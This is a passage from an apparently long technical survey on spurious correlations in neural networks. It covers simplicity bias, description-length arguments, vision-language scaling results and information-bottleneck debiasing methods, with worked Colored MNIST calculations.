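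Shah and colleagues prove that, on a simplified dataset, a network with one hidden layer learns the simple feature and barely changes its weights for the banded one. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) extend the theory to data that no straight boundary can separate. Early in training, the influential hidden units line up in a few directions, and adding units does not increase that number. Tsoy and Konstantinov also show that, for one family of datasets, the bias gets stronger late in training, so features from the middle of training may transfer better to new data.

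It is less clear how often the bias is this extreme in practice. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because separate features are hard to define in natural ones. Even on Colored MNIST the effect is partial, since Hong and colleagues' network learned something about shape.

### Counting the bits

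None of this tells us how much data would make a network switch to the right rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, approach the question through data compression. Suppose you want to send someone the labels for $N$ images that they already have. You could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever further information is needed to correct its predictions. A complicated rule takes more bits to describe but leaves less to correct. The *minimum description length* principle is to choose the rule with the smallest total:

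$$\hat p_N=\arg\min_p\big[L(p)+N\cdot D(p)\big].$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the best possible predictor. With little data, the first term dominates, so a simple rule gives the smallest total. As the number of labels grows, the extra bits add up, so a more accurate rule can give a smaller total even if it takes more bits to describe.

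Now compare a shortcut rule $s$ with a robust rule $r$ that is more complex and more accurate. Setting their total costs equal gives the number of images at which the robust rule starts to win:

$$L(s)+N D(s)=L(r)+N D(r)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad N_{\min}=\frac{L(r)-L(s)}{D(s)-D(r)}.$$

Take ten-colour Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting images, spread evenly over the nine other colours. Once you know the colour, the matching digit has a probability of 0.995 and each of the other nine has a probability of 0.005/9. The best possible colour rule therefore leaves

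$$-0.995\log_2 0.995-0.005\log_2\frac{0.005}{9}\approx 0.061$$

bits per image unexplained. A perfect shape rule leaves none. If the shape rule takes 5,000 bits more to describe, which is an assumed figure, it pays only after about 82,000 images. With 5% conflicting images, the colour rule leaves 0.445 bits per image, and the shape rule pays after about 11,000.

Colored MNIST has about 55,000 training images, which is between these two numbers. On this assumption, a network should follow colour when 0.5% of the images conflict with the colour pattern and shape when 5% do, which roughly matches the accuracies of 36.2% and 81.6% that Hong and colleagues measured. This is weak evidence for the theory, because any assumed figure between about 3,400 and 24,500 bits would give the same prediction. Memorising the exceptions would not save bits, because at 0.5%, listing the conflicting images with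 their correct digits would also take about 3,400 bits.

More data is not always better. Sometimes a third rule $b$ is even more complex than the robust one but more accurate in training, because it uses clues about which environment an image came from. The robust rule then stops winning at

$$N_{\max}=\frac{L(b)-L(r)}{D(r)-D(b)}.$$

The robust rule has the lowest total cost only between $N_{\min}$ and $N_{\max}$. If $N_{\min}$ is the larger of the two, it never does.

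Whether there is an upper limit on the dataset sizes at which training prefers shape to colour depends on whether shape fully determines the label. In ten-colour Colored MNIST it does, so no other rule can be more accurate and there is no upper limit. In the two-colour version, labels are noisy and colour predicts them better than shape does. If colour is also simpler, training prefers it at every dataset size.

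Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to decide whether coloured handwritten digits were below 5. In their first experiment, colour predicted the correct answer 75% of the time and shape always did. Small networks trained on few images relied on colour, while those trained on more images relied on shape.

In the second experiment, shape predicted the label correctly 85% of the time, and colour alone did not help. Each image also had a small watermark from one of two sets of 50 patterns. The watermark identified the environment, which determined which label each colour indicated. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could therefore predict every training label. Reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, then fell as the networks learned to use the watermarks. After that peak, more data of the same kind made the networks less robust.

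The team repeated the comparison while varying the noise and the number of watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. As the theory predicts, networks stopped using colour sooner when it was noisier, and took longer to start using the watermarks when there were more of them to memorise.

These predictions rely on an empirical measure of complexity. Marty and colleagues trained networks on one feature at a time and added up each network's excess loss until it had learned the feature. A feature counts as simple if a network needs few examples to learn it. The theory therefore uses how quickly networks learn each feature separately to predict which one a network will use, but it does not explain why colour is quick to learn. Real networks also switched between features more gradually than the theory implies, and the tests used small networks on tiny images with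 neatly separable features.

### Simplicity as a reason for good generalisation

Removing simplicity bias altogether might do more harm than good. Large networks can memorise random labels, so they could in principle fit their training data with rules that fail on every new sample. In practice they usually generalise well, and one popular explanation is that they favour simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) defend this position in a paper whose title summarises it, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. As *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* explains the argument, the probability that randomly chosen weights produce a function $f$ satisfies roughly

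$$p(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ is an estimate of the function's complexity and $a>0$ and $b$ are constants. Complex functions are therefore rare among the possible networks. If this is why deep learning works, the preference for colour over shape is a side effect of something useful.

But the argument is mainly about test data from the same distribution as the training data, where a simple rule that fits the training samples also tends to fit the test samples, whether or not it is a shortcut. If the correlation changes, the rule's simplicity is no reason to expect it to keep working. Pezeshki and colleagues make the same point about gradient starvation, which can prevent overfitting when the dominant feature remains reliable and cause failures when it doesn't.

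Simplicity doesn't guarantee good results on familiar data either. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) notes that a bias towards simple functions helps only if simple functions also describe the data, and that it probably hurts on more random data. Shah and colleagues' networks lost 5 percentage points of ordinary test accuracy by preferring the noisy simple feature. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory has a proof linking the simplicity of a whole class of models to generalisation, but that there is no such proof for the newer idea that individual models generalise because they are simple.

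The watermark experiment is perhaps the best reason to keep some simplicity bias. The intrinsic attribute was simpler than the spurious one, so the preference for simple rules protected the network from the spurious attribute. A method that only pushes networks towards complex features would have made them more likely to rely on it. Whether simplicity bias helps depends on whether the intrinsic attribute is simpler than the alternatives, which varies from dataset to dataset.

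### Pretraining and scale

The networks in most of these experiments started from random weights. Today it is more common to start from a network pretrained on a large and varied dataset. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to encode the robust rule, because the network already contains much of what the rule needs. If pretraining cut the assumed 5,000 bits in the earlier example to 500, the shape rule would save more bits than it adds after about 8,200 images instead of 82,000. Pretraining could also make backgrounds easier to recognise, which would reduce this advantage.

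Hermann and colleagues tested this by taking a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and training only a new last layer on Waterbirds. They report that pretraining helped, but changing the size, noise or detail of the background still affected how much the network relied on it.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on scale. It tested 194 CLIP-type models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. Models of this type learn to match images with captions and can then classify images without further training. The main measure was *worst-group accuracy*, a model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and bias attributes. In one test, CelebA, the models classified hair colour in photographs, with gender as the bias attribute. In the other, UrbanCars, they classified the type of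 car in composite images, with the background and a second object as the bias attributes.

The table shows rank correlations across the models, where 1 would mean that a larger value always goes with better performance.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

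Larger models tend to differ from smaller ones in more than size, so Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in the size of their image network. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars it did better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average change of −4.2 percentage points. The results varied widely, so the lack of a consistent benefit matters more than the average.

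Training data made a clearer difference. Models trained on a curated collection of about 2 billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two groups of models may differ in other respects, but comparisons between matched architectures also tended to favour larger and curated datasets. This fits the compression account, in which the training data determines how large a penalty a shortcut's errors carry.

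Even very large datasets contain correlations. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that CLIP's accuracy on a combination of concepts strongly correlates with how often the concepts occur together in its training data. The pattern also held for larger models that use CLIP to process images and a language model to answer questions. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that one such model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, reported absent objects in 56% to 65% of test images designed to suggest those objects through context alone. Additional training against these errors reduced the rate to between 12% and 23%.

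Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested 15 vision-language models on 124 multiple-choice questions about images with misleading cues. For example, a model might wrongly describe a person as wet because they are near a lake. The best score was 37.9%, slightly below the 40.7% expected from guessing, while the models scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Larger versions of a model did not reliably score higher. Llama 3.2 scored 37.9% with 11 billion parameters and 31.5% with 90 billion, whereas Qwen 2.5 improved from 33.9% with 7 billion to 37.9% with 32 billion.

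These scores exaggerate how often such models fail, because the team built the test from questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. They also date from early 2025 or before, and newer models have since replaced all the leading ones tested. The contrast between kinds of training is more informative. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on varied examples of misleading cues, its accuracy on types of cue absent from those examples rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. They also report a 14% loss in overall performance, which suggests the model had been relying on some of the same cues to answer ordinary questions correctly.

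## What an information bottleneck keeps and discards

An information bottleneck limits the number of bits that a network's representation carries about each input, whereas the description-length theory of Marty and colleagues counts the bits needed to write down a rule. A tight limit is meant to make the representation keep what the label depends on and drop the rest, including backgrounds, colours and other bias attributes.

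The complexity of a rule and the size of the code it produces can differ greatly. In Colored MNIST, a rule based on colour is much simpler than one based on shape, but recording one of ten colours takes as many bits as recording one of ten digits. Limiting the number of bits therefore does not by itself favour either rule.

### Entropy and mutual information

The *entropy* of a variable $Y$ is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

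$$H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A label that takes ten values equally often has an entropy of $\log_2 10\approx 3.32$ bits, and a label that is always 7 has none. The *conditional entropy* $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once you know another variable $Z$. The *mutual information* between the two is the reduction in uncertainty:

$$I(Z;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z).$$

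Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent. It is symmetric, so colour carries as much information about the digit as the digit does about colour. It measures every kind of statistical dependence in the same units, whatever the cause, so it cannot distinguish a spurious correlation from a legitimate one.

### The objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 2000. As Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, sets it out, the aim is a representation $Z$ of the input $X$ with as much information as possible about the label $Y$, subject to a limit on $I(X;Z)$. In practice, researchers usually replace the limit with a price $\beta$ per bit and maximise

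$$I(Z;Y)-\beta\, I(X;Z).$$

The interesting values of $\beta$ are between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is 0, extra information about the input is not penalized. If $\beta$ is 1 or more, no representation scores above zero, because $Z$ comes from the input alone and cannot contain more information about the label than about the input.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) defines two properties of an ideal representation. A representation $Z$ is *sufficient* if $I(X;Y\mid Z)=0$, meaning the input $X$ adds nothing about the label $Y$ once you know $Z$. A sufficient representation is *minimal* if you can compute it from any other sufficient one. In ten-colour Colored MNIST, the digit's identity is both, because it determines the label and contains no other details of the image, such as line thickness or an unusual colour. This is the argument for using a bottleneck against shortcuts, but it assumes that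 the network can reach a sufficient representation.

### The variational version

Neither term of the objective is easy to compute for a neural network. Both depend on how $Z$ is distributed over all possible inputs, which nobody can write down. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues made the method practical in 2016 by replacing each term with a bound. Kudo describes the construction, which has four steps:

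1. The encoder turns each input into a probability distribution $p_\theta(z\mid x)$, usually a Gaussian cloud with its own centre and width, and the network draws $z$ from that cloud. The added randomness is what limits the information.
2. A classifier $q_\phi(y\mid z)$ stands in for the true probability of the label given $z$. This gives a lower bound on the label information, $I(Z;Y)\ge H(Y)+\mathbb{E}[\log q_\phi(y\mid z)]$.
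3. A fixed distribution $r(z)$, typically a standard Gaussian, stands in for the overall distribution of $z$. This gives an upper bound on the cost, $I(X;Z)\le\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative.
4. Since $H(Y)$ is constant, training can ignore it and minimise

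$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta(z\mid x_i)}\big[\log q_\phi(y_i\mid z)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(z\mid x_i)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\Big).$$

The first part is ordinary cross-entropy, averaged over the random draws. The second part is zero if the encoder gives every image the same standard cloud, in which case $z$ carries no information about the image. To make images distinguishable, the encoder has to move or narrow the clouds. If the code is a single number, moving the centre from 0 to 2 adds about 2.9 bits to the second part, and shrinking the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 adds about 2.6.

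This loss has no term specific to shape or colour. The cross-entropy rewards any feature that predicts the training labels, as in ERM, and the penalty applies to any feature that distinguishes one image from another.

### A guarantee about nuisances

A *nuisance* is something that affects the input but is independent of the label, such as a smudge that falls on digits at random. Kudo cites a result by Achille and Soatto (2017): if a representation is sufficient, its information about a nuisance $N$ is at most $I(X;Z)$. A stronger version follows from the definitions:

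1. The label and the nuisance affect the representation only through the input, so $I(Z;Y,N)\le I(X;Z)$.
2. The left side equals $I(Z;Y)+I(Z;N\mid Y)$.
3. Because $N$ is independent of $Y$, $I(Z;N)\le I(Z;N\mid Y)$.

Together these give

$$I(Z;N)\le I(X;Z)-I(Z;Y).$$

If the network compresses $Z$ until it contains nothing beyond the label, the right side is zero and the nuisance is gone.

Kudo tested this effect with *label smoothing*, a common technique that moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. He shows that it acts as a bottleneck on a network's output. He trained networks to recognise CIFAR-10 objects partly covered by random handwritten digits, then trained a second classifier to read those digits from each network's last hidden layer. The second classifier could extract much less information about the digits from the networks trained with label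 smoothing, but those networks were not significantly more accurate on the objects.

The guarantee does not cover bias attributes, because a bias attribute is correlated with the label and the third step fails. For example, a code that records the correct digit for every image in Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting images contains 3.32 bits about the image, all of them about the label. It also contains 3.26 bits about colour, because a 7, for instance, is almost always blue, yet this amount would be zero according to the formula. Compression cannot remove those bits without also losing the digit. So even a network that uses only shape has a representation that contains much information about colour, at least on the training data.

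### Colored MNIST in bits

The same dataset can show which attribute a bottleneck keeps. Suppose a network can extract two codes from each image: its colour, and a reading of its shape that gives the right digit 98% of the time. Assume the errors are spread evenly over the other nine digits and do not depend on colour once the digit is known. Both codes are deterministic functions of the image, so $I(X;Z)$, the quantity the bottleneck penalises, is the entropy of the code.

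| What the code records | Information about the label (bits) | Cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 3.26 | 3.32 |
| Shape, right 98% of the time | 3.12 | 3.32 |
| Colour and the 98% shape reading | 3.30 | 3.57 |
| Shape, always right | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Colour and the perfect shape reading | 3.32 | 3.38 |

Colour and the 98% shape reading cost the same, and colour carries more label information, so colour scores higher at every $\beta$. Adding the shape reading to colour gains 0.042 bits of label information and costs 0.247 bits. It is worth adding only if

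$$\beta<\frac{0.042}{0.247}\approx 0.17.$$

Above that value of $\beta$, colour alone is the best of these codes until $\beta$ reaches about 0.98, when the penalty for keeping even colour outweighs the benefit. A low $\beta$ does not solve the problem either. A network that keeps both codes still does best in training by following colour whenever the two disagree, because colour is right in about 80% of those cases.

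If the shape reading is perfect, the outcome reverses, and shape alone is the best code at every $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Shape takes as many bits to encode as colour but carries more information about the label, and adding colour would take another 0.061 bits without adding any label information. The best code switches from colour to shape when the shape reading is right 99.5% of the time, the same as colour.

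More conflicting images help in the same way. If 5% of the images are conflicting, colour carries only 2.88 bits about the label, less than shape does when it is read with 98% accuracy. The best code then keeps only shape once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.23. In each case, compression removes whichever attribute predicts the label less well.

This calculation treats misread shapes as unavoidable, but a large network can memorise them. Kudo uses a result by Kolchinsky and colleagues (2018) about training sets in which no input has two different labels. For such sets, a code that records only the label achieves the best possible trade-off, with $I(Z;Y)=I(X;Z)=H(Y)$ on the training data. Kudo proves that a sufficiently flexible network trained with ordinary cross-entropy reaches this point if its output is used as the representation.

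Compressing a network's outputs may not lead it to the right rule. On the training data, a network that classifies by shape and one that classifies by colour and memorises the exceptions have outputs with the same label information and the same compression penalty. The objective measures only the information in the outputs, regardless of how the network computed them. A penalty on an earlier layer might distinguish the two networks if memorising exceptions leaves extra information there.

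### When compression selects the invariant feature

Ahuja and colleagues nevertheless prove that a bottleneck can help. Their simplest case is the earlier example, where shape and colour are each 0 or 1 and the label equals the shape, but a rule that mixes shape and colour can also classify every training example correctly.

If the invariant and spurious features agree 90% of the time, keeping both takes 1.47 bits and keeping either one takes 1 bit. A classifier that used only the spurious feature would misclassify a tenth of the samples, so the smallest code that allows zero error is the invariant feature alone. A learner that minimises entropy subject to zero error has to choose that code. This is the same as the perfect-shape case, but with two values instead of ten.

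Another of their examples has the opposite result. The label is the exclusive or of two invariant features (1 when exactly one of them is 1), but noise flips it with probability $q$. The spurious feature copies this noisy label and is wrong with a smaller probability $c^e$, which varies between environments. Take $q=0.25$ and an average $c^e$ of 0.15, as in the two-colour Colored MNIST. The invariant features take 2 bits to encode and carry 0.19 bits about the label, while the spurious feature takes 1 bit and carries 0.39. A bottleneck therefore excludes the features the classifier should use. A nonlinear network could merge the two invariant features into a single bit, but this bit would still predict the label less well than the spurious feature.

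What gives the spurious feature away is that its reliability changes between environments. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the bottleneck with the requirement from invariant risk minimisation (IRM) that one final classifier be the best choice in every training environment. With $\Phi$ as the representation, $w$ as the final classifier and $R^e$ as the average loss in environment $e$, their method solves

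$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \sum_e h\big(w\cdot\Phi(X^e)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1{|\mathcal E|}\sum_e R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\le r,\quad w\in\arg\min_{\tilde w}R^e(\tilde w\cdot\Phi)\ \text{for every } e.$$

Here $\mathcal E$ is the set of training environments, $r$ is the highest acceptable average loss and $h$ is the entropy of the output, with a little noise added to the output so that the entropy can't fall without limit. Ahuja and colleagues call this method IB-IRM. It picks the predictor with the least entropy among those that are accurate and invariant. Dropping the invariance requirement gives IB-ERM, which needs no environment labels.

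A third example needs both invariance and the entropy term. One spurious feature is a noisy copy of the invariant feature, and another is a noisy copy of the label after random flips. Invariance rules out the copy of the label, and the entropy term removes the copy of the invariant feature, which invariance allows.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 4 covers two settings. For fully informative features, it uses the linear classification model described earlier, in which noise flips labels with probability $q$. It assumes support overlap and a gap between the classes for the invariant features. It also assumes that the spurious features follow

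$$Z_{\text{spu}}=A\,Z_{\text{inv}}+W,$$

where $A$ is a matrix and $W$ is independent noise. Every solution of IB-ERM and IB-IRM then has the lowest possible error, $q$, in every environment, while ERM and IRM fail. The reason is that giving any weight to the spurious features lets $W$ into the output, which adds entropy and corrects no mistakes. The spurious features may even take values in new environments that never occurred in training.

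For partially informative features, the theorem concerns linear regression. IRM and IB-IRM succeed if there are more than $2d$ sufficiently varied training environments, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. ERM and IB-ERM fail if the spurious features are correlated with the label noise in at least one environment. Only IB-IRM has a guarantee in both settings, so Ahuja and colleagues recommend it when the setting is unknown.

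Theorem 5 concerns how quickly gradient descent stops using the spurious feature in the two-feature case. It eventually does so without any penalty, but this takes a very long time. In an example where the features agree 90% of the time, when the bottleneck has reduced the ratio of spurious to invariant weight to 0.001, the ratio without the bottleneck is still at least 0.09.

In practice, they do not minimise entropy directly. They use the variance of the representation, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so a small variance guarantees a low entropy. The training loss becomes

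$$\sum_e\Big(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\big\|\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2+\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)\Big),$$

with the gradient taken at $w=1$. A small gradient there means that no slight change to the final classifier would improve it in that environment.

The variance term resembles the penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues used against gradient starvation. Some of the benefit might therefore come from letting well-classified samples keep their influence on training rather than from removing information. The experiments do not distinguish between these two explanations.

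### How the methods performed

The first tests use artificial data and linear models. Example 2 imitates telling cows from camels, with animal features that completely determine the label. The background matches the animal in 95% to 99% of the training samples, depending on the environment, and its signal is a hundred times larger than that of the animal features. In Example 3, the animal features do not fully determine the label, and the background features add information whose meaning changes between environments. The table gives error rates, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

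| Test | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 2, three environments | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Example 2, six environments | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Example 3, three environments | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Example 3, six environments | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck solves Example 2 almost perfectly, as expected from the theory. In Example 3, no method does much better than guessing when there are three environments, and IRM does best when there are six. IB-IRM's error of 0.43 on Example 2 with six environments is surprising, because the theorem implies that it should succeed there. However, the theorem applies to exact solutions, while training minimises an approximation with two penalty weights to tune.

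The next table gives accuracies in per cent on image data. The version of Colored MNIST used here has ten colours and two training environments. Every digit has its matching colour in one environment, and at least 90% of digits do in the other. Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, with test images from a new location. The COCO images show objects on coloured backgrounds, and the test colours do not occur in training.

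| Test | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-colour Colored MNIST | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Two-colour Colored MNIST | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

On the ten-colour digits, the bottleneck raises accuracy by about 11.5 percentage points. This closes a little under a third of the gap to a network trained on randomly coloured digits, which reaches 99.0%. Compression should help on this dataset because the conflicting images, though fewer than 5% of the training set, are enough to make an accurate reading of shape more informative than colour.

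On the two-colour dataset, IB-ERM's 50.2% is no better than guessing, since there are two classes. The penalty seems to have stopped the network from using colour without getting it to use shape. Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weights for this dataset using samples from the test environment, which they describe as a limitation of all current approaches to the dataset. When they used only samples from the training environments, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%, as expected, because a classifier that uses colour does better on those samples. On the ten-colour dataset, both ways of choosing the weights gave similar results.

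### Two counterexamples

Theorem 4 assumes that the spurious features are a noisy version of the invariant ones. Deng and Jia show what happens when the spurious features are less noisy than the invariant ones. Ignoring label noise, the label in both of their counterexamples is 1 when a single invariant feature is positive and 0 when it is negative.

In one, the invariant number is the spurious number plus noise:

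| Environment | Spurious number | Noise | Invariant number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | −2 | −1 or 1 | −3 or −1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | −1 or 1 | 1 or 3 |
| Test | 1 | −2 or 2 | −1 or 3 |

The sign of the spurious number gives the right label throughout training. The number is also constant within each training environment, so its entropy there is zero, compared with 1 bit for the invariant number. A classifier that uses the spurious number satisfies every condition of IB-IRM and has the lowest possible entropy. In the test environment, it always predicts 1 and is wrong half the time.

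In the other counterexample, the invariant number is −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The spurious number is −1 or 1 in one training environment and −0.5 or 0.5 in the other, and its sign always matches the label. IB-IRM again selects the spurious number because its entropy is lower, at 1 bit compared with 2.58 bits for the invariant number. The test environment reverses the spurious number's sign, so the classifier gets every example wrong.

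Their Theorem 2 generalises this. ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail if a straight boundary separates the spurious features by label across all training environments and these features have less entropy than the invariant ones in each environment. Such a boundary is easier to find when the spurious features have many dimensions. Deng and Jia show that, in one of their settings, it probably exists if the number of environments is less than half the number of spurious dimensions. Image data could easily meet that condition.

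The examples depend on linear models, however. A nonlinear network could reduce the invariant number to its sign, which carries no more information than the sign of the spurious number. The bottleneck would then no longer favor the spurious number, but it would not favor the invariant one either.

Compression did harm in one of Deng and Jia's experiments, which used an artificial dataset. The spurious features had less entropy than the invariant ones, but the invariant features separated the classes by a much wider margin. With one training environment, ERM had an error of 0.16, because gradient descent tends to favour features with wide margins. Adding the bottleneck raised the error to 0.50.

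### Asking a person about altered examples

Their remedy, counterfactual supervision-based information bottleneck (CSIB), gets the missing information from a person. It works in rounds:

1. Train a linear model with IB-ERM and find which directions in the input space it uses.
2. Take one training example and make two altered copies. Set the directions that the model uses to large negative values in one copy and large positive values in the other, and leave everything else unchanged.
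3. Ask a person to label both copies.
4. If the labels are the same, the model was using spurious features. Remove those directions from the data and start again. If the labels differ, keep the model.

If a model had learned to use colour, the two copies might be a red 7 and a green 7. A person would label both 7, and the next round of training would exclude colour. Deng and Jia prove that the procedure succeeds for all three kinds of spurious correlation they consider, even with a single training environment. For one kind, they also assume that the spurious features separate the classes.

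The method needs only one comparison per round, but the comparison has to be meaningful. In a linear model, one can change the features in use without changing the rest. In a deep network, one would first have to separate the attributes, and extreme values might produce an image that nobody can label. Deng and Jia acknowledge that their guarantee does not extend to nonlinear models.

They tested CSIB on a two-colour Colored MNIST with the same correlations as the version described earlier. ERM and IB-ERM both scored 9.9%, almost exactly what a classifier using only colour would score. IRM scored 20.4%, IB-IRM 43.8% and CSIB 60.0%, so only CSIB did better than guessing. They selected the settings with 20 test samples, so these scores may be somewhat optimistic. They replaced entropy with variance, as Ahuja and colleagues did, and think this explains some of the unstable results on their artificial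 data.

### Newer uses of the bottleneck

More recent methods tend to give the bottleneck a smaller role or add another source of guidance. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) classifies the bottleneck as a generic constraint, in contrast to constraints that express something about the causes of the data.

Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, recognise that penalising $I(X;Z)$ does not separate the meaning of an image from cues about its source, because those cues may also predict the label. They penalise $I(X;Z\mid Y)$ instead, the information about the input beyond what the label already reveals. This sounds like a remedy for spurious correlations, but it is less of a change than it seems. Since the representation comes from the input alone,

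$$I(X;Z\mid Y)=I(X;Z)-I(Z;Y),$$

so the new objective is the old one with a different price. A weight of $\beta$ on the conditional term is equivalent to $\beta/(1+\beta)$ on the original term. In the Colored MNIST example, the network would still keep colour alone, once the new weight exceeded about 0.21.

The more substantial change Lyou and colleagues make is to use text. CLIP models, which match images with captions, can turn a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector, or list of numbers. They fix one text vector for each class and train the image network to place every image of that class close to it. To support this choice, they compared image and language encoders on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. The image encoders carried substantial information about the style of the picture, while the language encoders carried almost none, even though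 the captions described the style.

Lyou and colleagues' method reaches state-of-the-art accuracy on benchmarks with new styles, locations or similar changes. However, a text vector specifies where the images of a class should end up, not which features the network should use to map them there. In Colored MNIST, a network could learn to map every blue image to the vector for 7. Lyou and colleagues note a similar risk, that a large network may use different pathways for different domains to reach the same target. Their compression term is meant to prevent this, but it acts on the final representation, which could be the same whether the network uses one pathway or several.

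*Invariant Graph Learning Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to graphs, such as chemical molecules. The method assumes that the invariant features are fully informative, the setting where compression is most likely to work. But it also trains the network to preserve whatever graphs of the same class have in common. In a dataset like Colored MNIST, about 99% of pairs from the same class would share a colour, so this part of the training could preserve the shortcut.

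*Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a bottleneck only to filter noise from video, sound and text before combining them to detect sentiment, humour or sarcasm. Other parts of the system are then meant to separate the causal features from the shortcuts. Using the bottleneck this way fits the theory well, because the nuisance bound covers noise that is independent of the label.

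The term "information bottleneck" does not always refer to the same quantity. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026) describes a method that represents the causal and spurious features of skin images in two separate codes. Its "information bottleneck" penalises the information that the two codes share, not the information that either contains about the image. In Colored MNIST, perfect codes for digit and colour would share 3.26 bits, so reducing the shared information to zero would make at least one of them imperfect.

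In language models, a bottleneck can also weaken reliance on an attribute that is correlated with the label. Developers often train these models with a *reward model*, which learns from human ratings to score answers. People often prefer more detailed answers, so reward models learn to favour length itself. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that a bottleneck in the reward model made the resulting language model's answers significantly shorter, and that an added penalty shortened them further without reducing performance. Length is not a nuisance in the strict sense, so the bound does not explain the result. A likely reason is that length predicts people's ratings less well than content does, which would put this case on the favourable side of the Colored MNIST calculation.

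### Where an information penalty should work

Compression can be expected to remove a bias attribute if the network can extract the intrinsic attribute more accurately than the bias attribute predicts the label, and if the intrinsic attribute's code is no larger than the bias attribute's. Encoding the bias attribute then increases the compression penalty but adds little or no information about the label. If the bias attribute is the better predictor or has the smaller code, the same penalty can remove the intrinsic attribute instead. As in all of these theorems, new data must also stay within the range where the training data determines the decision boundary.

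The standard debiasing benchmarks are difficult by this measure. In Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% conflicting images, the type of corruption predicts the object correctly about 99.5% of the time. When Nam and colleagues trained a network on data without that correlation, it recognised only 80% of the test objects. A code for the object would have to be far more accurate than this to displace the corruption. The network could reach that accuracy on its training images by memorising them, but then the penalty on its output would not favour either rule. The training images also have no environment labels, so IB-IRM's invariance requirement cannot be used to choose between them.

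## Separate representations for intrinsic and bias attributes

An information penalty applies to every bit in a representation, whichever attribute it describes. Other methods keep both the intrinsic and the bias attribute but put them in separate parts of the representation, so that the classifier can use the intrinsic part and ignore the other. For Colored MNIST, one list of numbers would represent the digit and another its colour. Getting each attribute into the right list is hard when the training data has labels only for the digit.

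### Disentangled and compositional representations

A representation is *disentangled* if it has separate parts for separate attributes. There is no agreed formal definition, according to *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018). The usual intuition is that changing one attribute of the input should change only one part of the representation. For example, changing a blue 7 to green should change the part that represents colour but not the part that represents the digit.

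A representation is *compositional* if its parts can also be recombined meaningfully. For example, combining the digit code of a blue 7 with the colour code of a green 3 should produce a working code for a green 7. Disentanglement doesn't guarantee this. If every 7 in training was blue, a classifier may respond unpredictably to the new combination, even if each code is correct.

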